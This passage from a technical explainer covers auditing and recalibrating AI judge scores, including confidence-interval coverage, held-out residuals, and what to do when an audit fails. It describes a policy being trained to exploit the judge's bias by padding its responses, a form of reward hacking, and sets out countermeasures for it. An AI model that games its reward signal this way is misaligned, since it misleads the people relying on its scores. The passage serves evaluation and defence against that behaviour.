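In 50 runs, none of the 95% intervals calculated from raw judge scores contained the policy's true average. The intervals were narrow because they used thousands of scores, but they were centered on the wrong values, with a typical error of 0.083. Calibration reduced the typical error to 0.023, but intervals that ignored the uncertainty in the calibration map still contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan raised this to nearly 95% by adding the mean held-out residual to each estimate and refitting the map on many random resamples of the data. These coverage figures exclude the unhelpful policy, for which the map was not expected to hold.

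The audit flagged that policy: its mean residual was −0.31, so the map overrated it by almost a third of the scale. The other three new policies passed. The ranking was still correct because the unhelpful policy's inflated average remained below the others. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini judged its own code, and the audit showed that the calibrated scores were 0.065 too high.

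A shift of −0.31 is easy to detect, since the policy's answers were deliberately bad. More importantly, none of the five policies had trained against the judge. The experiment shows that a map can hold across models and prompts, but it does not test the running example, where training pushes the policy toward the judge's mistakes. The studies by Kenton and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues are better evidence about that case and give more reason for concern.

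### What to do when the audit fails

How a team should respond to a failed audit depends on whether it wants to measure the policy or keep training it. To measure the policy, the team can add the mean residual to every calibrated score. In the running example, this lowers the calibrated score for a judge score of 8 from 4.0 to 3.3 stars, and for a 9 from 4.5 to 3.8. These are the correct averages for the new policy, and refitting the map on the new responses gives the same values.

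Neither step helps with training, because padding a plain response still raises its judge score from 8 to 9 and its reward from 3.3 to 3.8 stars. The team has to change how the map scores padded responses relative to plain ones, for instance with the two-stage isotonic method. The new map would give the plain response 4.1 stars and the padded one 3.6, so padding would lower the reward.

The audit labels help fit the new map. About 20 of the 200 original anchors were padded, so the estimated difference between padded and plain responses had a standard error of 0.33 stars. If the team adds 200 ratings of the new policy's responses, 160 of them padded, the standard error falls to 0.14. The bias is easier to measure because training made padded responses more common, provided the bias is the same size in both sets of responses.

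After retraining, the team needs another audit with new ratings, because the policy may now exploit a different weakness. Having people rate responses from several points during training is also useful. If their ratings peak early while the reward keeps rising, the team can go back to the version with the highest ratings, then confirm the choice on a separate sample.

If the team can't refit the map, Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting the policy's average quality. The ranking of policies can still be correct after a failed audit, as it was in the experiment, but only if the shift is smaller than the gap between the policies' calibrated averages. Suppose the judge's calibrated averages are 4.3 stars for the new policy and 4.1 for the old one. If the new policy's mean residual is −0.7 and the old one's is zero, people would rate them 3.6 and 4.1 on average, which reverses the order.

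A successful audit also goes out of date. *PromptOps* (2026) describes "judge drift", in which an unchanged judge comes to agree less with people because users' behaviour, the application's rules or the mix of cases has changed. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format for AI judges, asks teams to state how often they will re-evaluate their judges. At a minimum, the team in the running example should repeat the audit after each new round of training, after any change to the judge's model or prompt, and when its users begin asking for different things.
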